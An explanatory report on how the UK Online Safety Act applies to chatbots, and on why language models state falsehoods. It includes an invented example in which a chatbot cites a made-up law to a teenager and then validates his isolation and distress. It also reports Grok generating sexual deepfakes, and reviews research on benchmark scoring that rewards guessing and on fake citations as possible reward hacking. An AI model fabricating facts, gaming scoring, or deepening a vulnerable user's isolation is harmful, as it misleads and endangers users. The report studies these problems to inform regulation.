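# Chatbot conversations on regulated online services: false content, escalating dialogues and providers' duties to users

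## What is a chatbot on a regulated service, and how can a conversation with it do harm?

A chatbot is a program that converses with a user in text or speech. Older chatbots followed scripts, but nearly all of today's run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. People use chatbots in standalone apps, social media and messaging apps, and search engines. Some use companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character and continue the relationship from day to day.

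Most of these conversations are harmless and many are useful, but some have gone badly wrong. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, mentions reports of chatbots that encouraged people to harm themselves or take their own lives, and of people using chatbots to imitate others, including the dead. The UK's main online safety law, the Online Safety Act 2023, deals mostly with social media and search engines. How well it fits a chatbot depends partly on how the chatbot works.

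### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. Nearly all the probability goes to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over many possible tokens after "The best thing to do about my sister is", so the same question asked twice can get different answers. This basic process does not check whether a sentence is true before the user reads it.

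The text that the model continues is much longer than the user's last message. The provider (the company that controls the service through which the user reaches the chatbot) uses software to assemble this text anew for every reply. The text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider has written and the user normally never sees. The prompt might give the chatbot a name and a cheerful manner, and rule out some subjects. The conversation so far follows. The software has to include it each time because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, and it cuts or summarises the oldest part of the conversation when the text gets too long for the model.

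Many chatbots also have a memory. The software saves facts from earlier conversations, such as the user's name or a recent bereavement, and adds them to the text when a new conversation starts. *Talking to machines*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes the line between AI companions and everyday AI assistants as increasingly blurred, since both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction.

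When a chatbot searches the web, the software runs a query and adds passages from the results to the text the model reads before writing its reply. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* groups chatbots that search, such as ChatGPT, with the AI summaries now on ordinary results pages, such as Google's AI Overviews. The passages give the model information beyond its training, but it can still misreport a page, and the page itself can be wrong.

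A provider may also add filters, often smaller models that sort text into categories such as sexual content or self-harm. One filter can screen the user's message before it reaches the chatbot, and another can screen the reply before the user sees it. If a filter flags the text, the service can block it, replace it with a fixed message or display a helpline number. A filter that judges each message by itself can miss harmful conversations in which no single message looks alarming.

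The provider is often a different firm from the one that trained the model. A small company can rent access to a large developer's model and add its own system prompt, memory and filters. Two services that run on the same model can therefore treat the same user quite differently, and a provider can change much about its chatbot without retraining the model.

### A false answer and a slow slide

In this invented example, Sam is sixteen and uses a chatbot inside a social media app. He asks whether the school counsellor would keep a conversation private. The chatbot replies that, under the "Pupil Disclosure Act 2019", counsellors must report everything to parents. No such Act exists, but the reply is fluent and includes a title and date, so Sam believes it and drops the idea of seeing the counsellor.

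That is a hallucination, a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact. The name is a little misleading, since the model doesn't perceive anything. It has produced text that resembles a typical answer to a legal question.

Sam keeps talking to the chatbot instead. That evening he describes a quarrel with two friends, and the chatbot replies that their behaviour sounds hurtful. On Tuesday he wonders whether they ever liked him, and the chatbot agrees that real friends would not act this way. By Thursday, after about ninety messages, he writes that nobody else understands him, and the chatbot replies that it will always be there and that he owes the others nothing. At one o'clock on Saturday morning he writes that he is tired of everything, and the chatbot answers that this makes complete sense after the week he has had.

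A moderator who saw any one of those replies alone would probably let it through. In sequence, they leave a teenager cut off from his friends and awake in the middle of the night, with no follow-up to a remark that a teacher or parent would have asked about. This is an escalating dialogue, a conversation whose content grows more harmful over successive turns, though each reply may look minor by itself. This happens partly because each agreeable reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one.

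The two harms need different checks. Anyone can look up whether an Act of Parliament exists, but Sam's later conversation may not contain a single false sentence, and a person would have to read a long stretch of it to see the harm. The harms can also make each other worse. Here, a made-up law ruled out the one adult Sam had thought of going to.

Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, deals with risks that develop gradually. Children of the Digital Age, a group that teaches online safety to families and schools, summarises the paper in *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). According to that summary, a chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance, and the concern may lie more in how the interaction develops over time than in any particular response. The group cautions that researchers still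 need to establish how often such patterns occur and what effects they have.

The word "escalation" has two nearly opposite meanings here. A conversation escalates when it gets worse, but staff in call centres and clinics escalate a case when they pass it to someone with more skill or authority. A company's "escalation policy" is normally a set of rules for doing that. Sam's conversation got worse all week, and nobody passed it on to such a person. To keep the two meanings separate, this report uses "escalating dialogue" for a conversation that gets worse and "crisis handoff" for the steps by which a chatbot recognises a user in danger and directs or transfers that user to human help. A handoff may be needed without an escalating dialogue, because some users say in their first message that they are in danger.

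### How a chat differs from a feed

On a social media feed, people write the posts and a ranking system chooses which ones each user sees. A post may reach thousands of users, any of whom can report it, argue with it or warn anyone who seems to take it seriously. When a moderator removes the post, it disappears for everyone, and software can then recognise and block copies.

Hardly any of this carries over to a chatbot. The software composes each reply for one person, in private, and no other user sees it. Nobody else is there to object. Deleting a bad reply protects nobody else, because the next user in the same state will get different words. On the other hand, the provider of a chatbot has something that a social media company lacks, which is control over the machinery that writes half of every conversation. It can also, in principle, examine both sides of the exchange from beginning to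 end. (Whether users would want that is another matter.)

The typical visit to an AI companion platform seems to be short, although some of these private conversations go on for hours. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a study of traffic to these platforms, put the average session worldwide at 3.5 minutes. It estimated that the UK makes between 46 million and 91 million visits a month. Romantic and sexual companion sites accounted for 44% of UK visits, against 30% globally. Their users spent less time per session and returned less often than users of mixed companions, which combine romance with coaching, mental health and personal support.

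That average is a useful corrective, but it is less informative about escalating dialogues than it might seem. The mean could be 3.5 minutes even if a small group of people talk for most of the night. Session length is also a poor measure of a conversation that the software saves and resumes. Sam's ran from Monday to Saturday, and a traffic counter could have logged it as twenty short visits. If that is right, the mixed companions deserve at least as much attention as the sexual ones, since people return to them more.

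### How many people in the UK use chatbots

The best recent figures come from research that Ofcom published on 24 November 2026. Ofcom's announcement, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), reports that young people are leading adoption and that both children and adults are turning to chatbots for companionship. Researchers surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. The adult figures come from 2,081 people in Great Britain. The table draws on second-hand accounts of the research in a Bengali-language news report by bdnews24.com (2026) and the article by Children of the Digital Age.

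| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users aged 8–17 | Used a chatbot in the previous six months | 81% |
| Chatbot users aged 8–17 | Use one every day | 35% |
| Chatbot users aged 8–17 | Use one weekly | 82% |
| Chatbot users aged 8–17 | Ask questions or explore their interests | 54% |
| Chatbot users aged 8–17 | Schoolwork or homework | 53% |
| Chatbot users aged 8–17 | Company, or someone to talk to | 9% |
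| Teenagers aged 13–17 | Role-play with a chatbot | Just over a third |
| Adults | Used a chatbot recently | 64% |
| Adults | Talked with an AI character | 12% |
| Adults | Mental health purposes | 8% |

The 81% includes children who tried a chatbot once in six months as well as those who talk to one every evening, so daily use is a better guide to exposure. Daily users are 35% of all users, or about 28% of the online children in the survey. (The weekly figure must include daily users, because the two percentages would otherwise total more than 100%.) The 9% of users who wanted company are roughly 7% of online children, or about two in a class of thirty.

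Sources disagree about which ages the 81% covers. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives 11 to 17, while bdnews24.com and Children of the Digital Age give 8 to 17. The wider range is more likely to be right, because it matches the ages that the researchers surveyed and Ofcom's own headline about "UK children". The difference matters to anyone citing the figure for primary school pupils.

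The gap between children and adults is too wide to be sampling error, which would move either percentage by only about two points in a simple random sample of this size. The comparison is still rough because the children's figure covers internet users across the UK and the adults' figure covers Great Britain.

These numbers record what people reported doing, not whether it harmed them. As Children of the Digital Age points out, a child may enjoy a fictional conversation without forming any attachment, while another who asks for advice about a friend may never think of the conversation as company. Sam, who began with a question about school, could easily have ticked "ask questions". So the 9% is probably a poor count of the children who have personal conversations with chatbots, and I expect it is too low.

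Australian figures look similar. eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and early March 2026 and found that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. The two small percentages measure slightly different things, since eSafety counted kinds of product and Ofcom counted reasons for use. The reason for use is probably more informative, because assistants and companions are growing more alike.

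### Regulated services and safety duties

A regulated service is an online service that meets the definitions in a safety law and must therefore fulfil the law's duties. In Britain, that law is the Online Safety Act. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, says the Act requires services to have systems and processes to protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful content. The Act's duties on illegal content have been in force since March 2025, and Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027.

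If Sam's provider owed a duty of this type for everything its chatbot wrote, it would have to work out in advance how the chatbot could hurt someone, which a ban on certain words would not require. Foreseeable cases include a lonely teenager talking to the chatbot at night and a wrong answer about where to find help. The provider would estimate how likely and how serious each harm was, and record its reasoning in writing so that a regulator could examine it later. It would then have to reduce those risks, perhaps by rewriting the system prompt or by having a filter read the last fifty messages together. The regulator would judge whether these precautions were adequate, so neither one terrible reply nor a clean record so far would by itself show whether the provider had complied.

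Ofcom is the regulator under the Act. It issues codes of practice with measures that services can take to comply, and it can fine companies that fail in their duties. It can also apply for court orders requiring other businesses to stop providing services to an offending company or to block access to it, as Woodhouse explains.

In principle, a duty to assess and reduce risk suits escalating dialogues rather well, because a provider can assess the design of a whole conversation. But the Act ties its duties to kinds of content. Woodhouse's examples of what services must keep from children include bullying content and material that promotes or encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Very little of what the chatbot wrote to Sam fits any of those descriptions.

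The Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. It also covers any chatbot that meets one of those definitions or forms part of such a service. Ofcom said in December 2025 that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Sam's chatbot is covered because it is part of a social media app. If the same model and system prompt were used in a standalone companion app that met those three conditions, then on Ofcom's description the provider would owe him no duty under the Act, even if the conversation were identical.

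## Which chatbots, and which of their words, does the UK Online Safety Act cover?

Sam's chatbot belongs to a regulated service, but its private replies to one person may still fall outside the Act's main safety duties, because the Act ties those duties to kinds of content. Whether the Act covers a service and whether it covers a given reply are therefore separate questions. Ofcom (2026) said in an update on 3 February that the Act does not regulate everything a chatbot generates, even where the chatbot is in scope.

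### Three ways for a service to come under the Act

The first way a chatbot service can fall under the Act is as a user-to-user service. Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines this as an internet service on which one user can encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared. According to the explanatory notes to the Act, a function that allows sharing is enough, even if nobody uses it and however little of the service's content comes from users.

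Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) lists chatbot features that meet this test, including a way to send the chatbot's output to other users, a group chat in which several people talk to the same bot, and a library where users publish characters for others to talk to. Ofcom wrote the letter after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and after users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

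The Act can also cover a chatbot as a search service if it is or includes a search engine that lets people search more than one website or database. Ofcom gives the example of an assistant that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums.

The provider of a small companion app that buys its web search results from another company might argue that the app is outside the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Under section 229, a service does not "include" a search engine if whoever controls the engine controls no other part of the service. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, treats it as an open question whether some AI services control a search engine or merely use someone else's. Ofcom could reply that the app is itself a search engine, since the definition covers any "functionality which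 enables a person to search some websites or databases".

The last way a chatbot can fall under the Act is by generating pornography. Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers pornographic content that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user can see it, "no matter for how short a time". But the section excludes content that consists only of text, so a companion chatbot that sends explicit pictures is covered, while equally explicit written messages would not bring it under this section. Ofcom's usual summary, that a chatbot outside the Act "cannot generate pornographic content", omits this exception. The duty is also narrow. The provider must use highly effective age checks to keep children from normally encountering the material, and keep a written record of how it does so.

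A chatbot that takes none of these routes meets all three conditions that Ofcom published in December 2025 and is outside the Act.

The Act also applies to foreign companies whose services have links with the UK. A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. A user-to-user or search service also has them if it poses a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. Exempt services include internal business tools and services that schools provide for education. If the governing body of Sam's school had run a homework chatbot, its duties to him would have come from safeguarding law.

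The duties in the *Online Safety Act 2023* fall on the provider of a service. Under section 226, the provider of a user-to-user service is whoever controls who can use the user-to-user part, and the provider of a search service is whoever controls the search engine's operations. A developer that only rents its model to the operator of a character app would not normally be the provider, however much of the app's text the model generates.

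### When a private reply counts as content

Part 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* contains the duties to assess and reduce risk. On a user-to-user service, these duties apply to user-generated content, which section 55 defines as content that a user has generated on the service, or uploaded or shared there, and that "may be encountered by another user".

Under section 55, content that a user produces with an automated tool they "applied" still counts as the user's own. A bot can itself count as a user, but only if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and the provider does not control the bot.

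The chatbot's replies to Sam are not user-generated content. The chatbot belongs to the social network, so it is not a user. Even if Sam generated the replies himself by using the tool, nobody else on the network could encounter them. If he posted a screenshot of the conversation, the post would be user-generated content, and the network's duties would apply to it.

Winston Taylor also takes the view that output from accounts the provider controls is not user-generated content, whether a chatbot or a person writes it. The firm adds that the chatbot may still belong in the network's risk assessment. But for user-to-user services, Part 3 covers only risks arising from regulated user-generated content, so it is unclear what the network would have to do about the chatbot's private replies. Being on a regulated service may therefore make almost no difference to Sam.

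### The dispute over user-made characters

Character libraries are harder to classify because the person who makes a chatbot is usually not the person who talks to it. Ofcom took a broad view in its 2024 letter, writing that the Act regulates any text, images or videos created by "user chatbots" as user-generated content.

Rei-Anderson (2026), a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, calls this interpretation questionable in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*. The objection relies on the second condition in section 55, that another user may encounter the content. No other user can encounter a reply that stays in the chat between a user and a bot, so the reply would probably not be regulated.

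Whether Rei-Anderson or Ofcom is right depends largely on who generates the reply. Suppose that Ana publishes a character and Ben talks to it. If Ben generates the replies by typing prompts, only Ben sees them and Rei-Anderson is right. If Ana generates them by applying a tool, Ben is "another user" and Ofcom is right. Ofcom doesn't spell out this argument in its letter, but it is probably the best one available. Winston Taylor's observation that section 55 depends on who applies the tool, not on who controls it, supports the argument, because Ana would not need any control over the underlying model.

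Still, saying that Ana generated the reply Ben receives uses the word "generated" rather loosely. She may have written one paragraph of description months ago, and she never sees Ben's conversation. The provider's model produces each reply from her paragraph, Ben's messages and the provider's own instructions.

Ofcom could instead argue that Ana's character is itself a user, so Ben is encountering another user's content. This argument works only if the provider does not control the character. But the provider runs the model behind it, can filter what it writes and can presumably delete it.

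On balance the text supports Rei-Anderson, though less strongly than the objection suggests. Ofcom's later wording has also moved in that direction. In a note to its February 2026 update, Ofcom says Part 3 covers AI-generated content only when users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. It gives a one-to-one chatbot exchange, without searching or sharing, as an example of what Part 3 excludes. But Ofcom has not obviously abandoned its 2024 position, since its December 2025 explainer refers readers to the letter for more detail. The 2024 position and the 2026 note are consistent only if talking to someone else's character counts as sharing.

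Both sides should be able to agree that the public parts of a character, such as the name, picture and description Ana publishes, are ordinary user-generated content. A library that hosts a clone of a dead child has to deal with that page if it is illegal or harmful to children, whatever the status of the private chats.

Share buttons raise a different problem, which the sources on section 55 hardly discuss. The section covers content that "may be" encountered by another user, and that arguably includes any reply with a share button beside it. In the body of its February update, Ofcom wrote that a chatbot's images are in scope if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot". The note to that passage has "shared by users with each other", which seems to mean sharing that has actually happened. If the possibility of sharing is enough, adding a share button could bring nearly every private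 reply into Part 3, and removing it would take them all out again, which would be an odd result. Neither this question nor the one about Ana and Ben has an authoritative answer, and Winston Taylor expected in May 2026 that settling the uncertainties in this area would take enforcement action or further guidance.

### Replies that draw on the web

The definition for search services, in section 57 of the Act, is more generous to the user. Search content is whatever a user may encounter in or via search results, apart from paid advertisements and news publishers' material. Search results are content that the search engine presents in response to a user's search request. The request can be typed or spoken, so a question to a chatbot can qualify. "Via" covers the page a user reaches by clicking on a result, but not anything the user goes on to from that page.

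Search results don't have to be visible to anyone else, so the obstacle that section 55 poses for private chats does not arise. It is unclear whether the Act covers the summary that the model writes. Rei-Anderson thinks that the Act covers at most what the chatbot finds, and perhaps not even that, because section 57 refers to a request "made by the user" and the chatbot may be searching on the user's behalf. Winston Taylor, however, points out that the definition is not limited to copies of third-party content.

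The Act's wording seems to favour the law firm here. "Content presented to a user" is a broad phrase, and section 226 includes operations that "generate responses" to search requests in its description of a search engine's operations. Strictly, that description applies only to identifying the provider, but it would be strange if a search engine generated responses for one purpose and not for the other. Rei-Anderson's point about the request has more force when the software runs a search the user did not ask for.

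If this is right, the Act's coverage can change from one reply to the next. Suppose Sam asks a web-searching assistant when the local youth centre opens. The assistant looks it up, so its answer is probably search content. He then writes that nobody else understands him, and the model answers without searching, so that reply is not search content. On a service that regularly switches between the two, replies to personal messages are the most likely to go unregulated, since they don't usually require a web search.

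### Four services put through both tests

The table applies both tests to four invented services. None of them generates pornography, and the last column is about a private reply that the user does not share.

| Service | Is the service covered? | Is a private reply covered by Part 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Library of characters that users make for one another | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Yes on the view in Ofcom's 2024 letter; probably not according to Rei-Anderson |
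| Assistant that searches the web | Yes, as a search service, if the provider controls the search engine | Probably, if the reply presents search results; no, if the model answered without searching |
| Social network's own chatbot, such as Sam's | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service | Almost certainly not, unless the chatbot searched the web for the reply |
| Standalone chatbot | No | No |

Suppose all four chatbots told Sam that it made complete sense to be tired of everything. The provider of the first might owe a duty about those words, but the providers of the other three would owe none unless the reply came from a web search.

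A provider can also change its position in the table by changing a feature. If the standalone chatbot began to produce explicit images, its provider would have to check users' ages before showing the images, but Part 3 would still not apply to the chatbot's conversations. If the provider added a character library, the dispute about Ana and Ben would apply to the chatbot too.

### What the duties target

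Even when a reply passes both tests, the Part 3 safety duties apply only if it is illegal or harmful to children. The provider must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, minimise how long it stays up, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. The provider must also aim to keep some categories of harmful content, including pornography, away from all children, and to protect children in at-risk age groups from other categories. A residual category covers harmful content that the Act does not list. Winston Taylor notes that this category depends on the content's impact on children, not on who or what produced it.

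False content does not trigger either set of duties just because it is false. The made-up "Pupil Disclosure Act 2019" misled Sam, but a wrong statement about counsellors' legal obligations is neither a crime nor one of the listed kinds of content that harm children. The same would be true if the chatbot had searched the web first.

A false statement can come within the duties for a reason other than its falsity. If a chatbot told a fifteen-year-old that a week without food is safe, the reply might count as encouraging an eating disorder. The duties would apply because of the encouragement, so an accurate reply with the same effect would count too. The Act does make it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, intending to cause harm. A hallucination is hard to fit into that offence, because ordinarily nobody knew the statement was false or meant it to hurt anyone.

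Intention is a problem for illegal content more generally, because many offences require the person to have intended or known something. A provider deciding whether content is illegal has to consider whether this mental element is present. Under the Act, content from a bot can amount to an offence. Winston Taylor reads this as dealing only with conduct, which leaves open whose state of mind counts, whether it is the chatbot's, the user's or the provider's. The firm suggests that intent might be easier to infer for a chatbot that follows fixed rules than for one whose replies are less predictable. Without the mental element, there may be no illegal content for the duty to cover. The children's duties avoid most of this difficulty, so they are probably more useful for chatbot conversations.

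Section 234 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines harm as physical or psychological, and includes the cumulative harm that can arise when someone encounters content repeatedly, or one kind of content in combination with another. This definition seems to fit an escalating dialogue, since a provider can't dismiss a series of messages merely because each does little damage by itself. But the section only defines harm from content, and doesn't extend the Act to more kinds of content. It could help a child on a character library if Ofcom's view of section 55 is right, but it doesn't help Sam, whose chatbot's replies were not user-generated content.

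Rei-Anderson argues that the Act's overall design fits chatbots poorly. The Act requires user-to-user services to consider in their risk assessments how easily, quickly and widely content can spread, which makes sense for posts but is an odd question about a private chat. A chatbot may also do harm without generating anything that is illegal or harmful in itself. Winston Taylor similarly considers takedown systems and complaints procedures, two of the measures in Ofcom's 2024 letter, almost certainly insufficient for chatbots.

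### The investigations of X and Novi

In January 2026, Ofcom opened two investigations into AI chatbot services, both about sexual material rather than false answers or escalating conversations.

The larger case concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot, which has an account on the social network X and is also available as a separate service. According to widespread reports, people were using the account to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and announced a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 15 January, Ofcom reported that X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records a plan for Ofcom's researchers to examine X and Grok in February and March using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices.

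Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service in the same way. Other users encounter Grok's pictures when they circulate on X. But a picture that Grok makes for one person in its own app, without searching the web, is neither user-generated content nor search content if nobody else on the service can see it. The Part 3 duties on illegal content then do not apply, even if the picture is clearly illegal. Creating or requesting such an image became an offence on 6 February 2026, but that offence does not itself give the provider a duty under Part 3.

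That left the Online Safety Act's rules on pornography, and in February Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks. These checks are meant to keep children away from pornographic images, and they don't protect an adult whose face appears in one. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, which it could do without relying on the Act's definitions. Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Act to AI services.

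Ofcom's case page on X's provider, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), explains that accounts without a completed age check could still reach age-restricted pornography in certain circumstances. X changed its systems after Ofcom raised the problem. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to the duties about illegal content, setting aside its assessment of the children's duties without making findings on them. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had complied. It also cites Reuters findings that Grok was still generating sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

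Ofcom itself is more cautious about how close a decision is. It was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice, which it must do before making any final decision against X. The case remained open at the start of December 2026, with an update due by the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

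A decision might clarify what section 55 means by a tool "applied by the user". If X controls the Grok account, the account is not a user, and Ofcom may have to treat the person who typed the prompt as having generated the picture. It could also rely on users who shared the pictures. Neither approach would settle how the Act applies to private conversations, because others could see the pictures on X.

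The second investigation, which Ofcom (2026) announced on 15 January, concerns Novi Ltd, the company that runs the AI companion service Joi.com. In late 2025 the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom suspected that Novi lacked highly effective age checks and had not carried out and recorded an assessment of whether children were likely to use the service.

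Ofcom has already taken enforcement action over age checks. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a January 2026 summary by the law firm Katten, reports six fines under the Act by then, including penalties for an AI "nudification" site that had no robust age checks.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) cites the Part 3 duties in sections 12 and 36, not section 81, the age-check duty for pornography that a provider's own tools generate. Ofcom therefore seems to regard Joi.com as a user-to-user service with pornographic content that counts as user-generated, though the case page does not give its reasoning. If that content includes what characters send to one user in private, Ofcom will have to defend the broad reading in its 2024 letter. The page still listed the case as open in June 2026, with no provisional decision.

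## Why do chatbots state falsehoods, and how often?

The Online Safety Act does not target falsehood as such, so providers largely decide how hard to work on accuracy. How much they can improve it depends on what causes the errors.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

The first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token, is called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this stage would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. (Three of the four worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.)

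Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their running example. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but nothing in a person's name indicates when they were born. A model that has processed thousands of obituaries will have learned that a date follows "was born on". If a particular person's birthday was not among them, the model still gives nearly all the probability to dates, and the software picks one. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

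Their proof compares generating true statements with what looks like an easier job, sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A statement counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem is then:

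error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are few ways to be right and many to be wrong. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it judges valid and the share of the source text that those statements really make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

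The factor of two arises because falsehoods make up half the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. The model generates any falsehood it wrongly judges valid with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The model can also err by rejecting true statements. Calibration means that it gives the statements it rejects about as much total probability as the source text does. The true statements among them receive at most |V|/|E| of probability in total, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

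For birthdays missing from the training text, sorting is no better than chance, so the sorting error is close to one half and the bound on generated errors is close to 100%.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using an idea of Alan Turing's. If many of the species in a birdwatcher's notebook appear only once, the next bird has a good chance of being a species that isn't in the notebook. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in the text. The phone number of a small local helpline is much more like an obscure birthday, so models are probably more likely to get it wrong.

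Models state falsehoods partly because they lack facts, but they also copy errors from their training text and can be badly suited to a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, probably in part because it processes tokens rather than letters. A related model that spelled the word out first counted correctly.

Kalai and colleagues argue that none of this makes falsehoods unavoidable in a finished product. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because few people would want a chatbot as limited as that program. A chatbot that attempts every question will get some wrong, and its provider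 can avoid some of those errors by having it decline more questions.

The theory is also less about truth than its title might suggest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 work extends, a fact is any statement that the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, so real error rates may well be higher than the bound.

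### Marking that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it helpful and accurate. This post-training teaches it, to some extent, to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining false answers largely on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong, and only one gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

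Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should guess, even if its chance of being right were only 5%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still scores one point and "I don't know" still scores zero. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points (misprinted as two in the 2025 preprint). The same guess now has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. In general, a guess made with confidence p has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests assistants that answer from a stock of documents, deducts four points for a wrong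 answer, so answering has a positive expected score only above 80% confidence.

In the published version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add some evidence that scoring models on accuracy alone favours models that make more errors. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. The other, GPT-5-mini, makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but its accuracy score is slightly lower.

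They also ran an experiment on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, and the system declined to answer if the two replies were inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer seeking accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, though not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four would have scored better by never answering.

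A model can therefore score high on accuracy and still give many wrong answers when it could have declined to answer. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got a record 57% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge. The website Live in the Future reports that the model's hallucination rate on the same test was nearly nine in ten. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to somewhat less than 39% of the whole test and rarely declined to answer.

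It is harder to show that marking caused this behaviour. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to compare open models before and after post-training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Such a rise would be expected if developers reward answers that merely look well sourced. Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be steepest where inventing a source was most tempting, but it wasn't. The models may instead have become better at following instructions, including those they could not follow honestly. Settling the matter would require changing the reward during training and checking whether the rate of invented citations changed with it.

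It is also unclear how much a new marking scheme would change. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on twelve versions of small open models. Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. The small models therefore responded to the wording but not to the stakes, whereas the four large ones responded to the stakes too weakly. Developers could presumably train models to do this, but when Moon tried it on one small model, the trained versions did not follow the rule reliably.

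The scoring argument seems sound, because when wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. No one yet knows what share of the false statements made by today's chatbots results from this kind of scoring.

### When the chatbot searches the web

Web search ought to help with obscure facts, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it did. But searching doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing useful. It also introduces new errors, because the model can misread a page, rely on an outdated one or attribute a claim to the wrong one.

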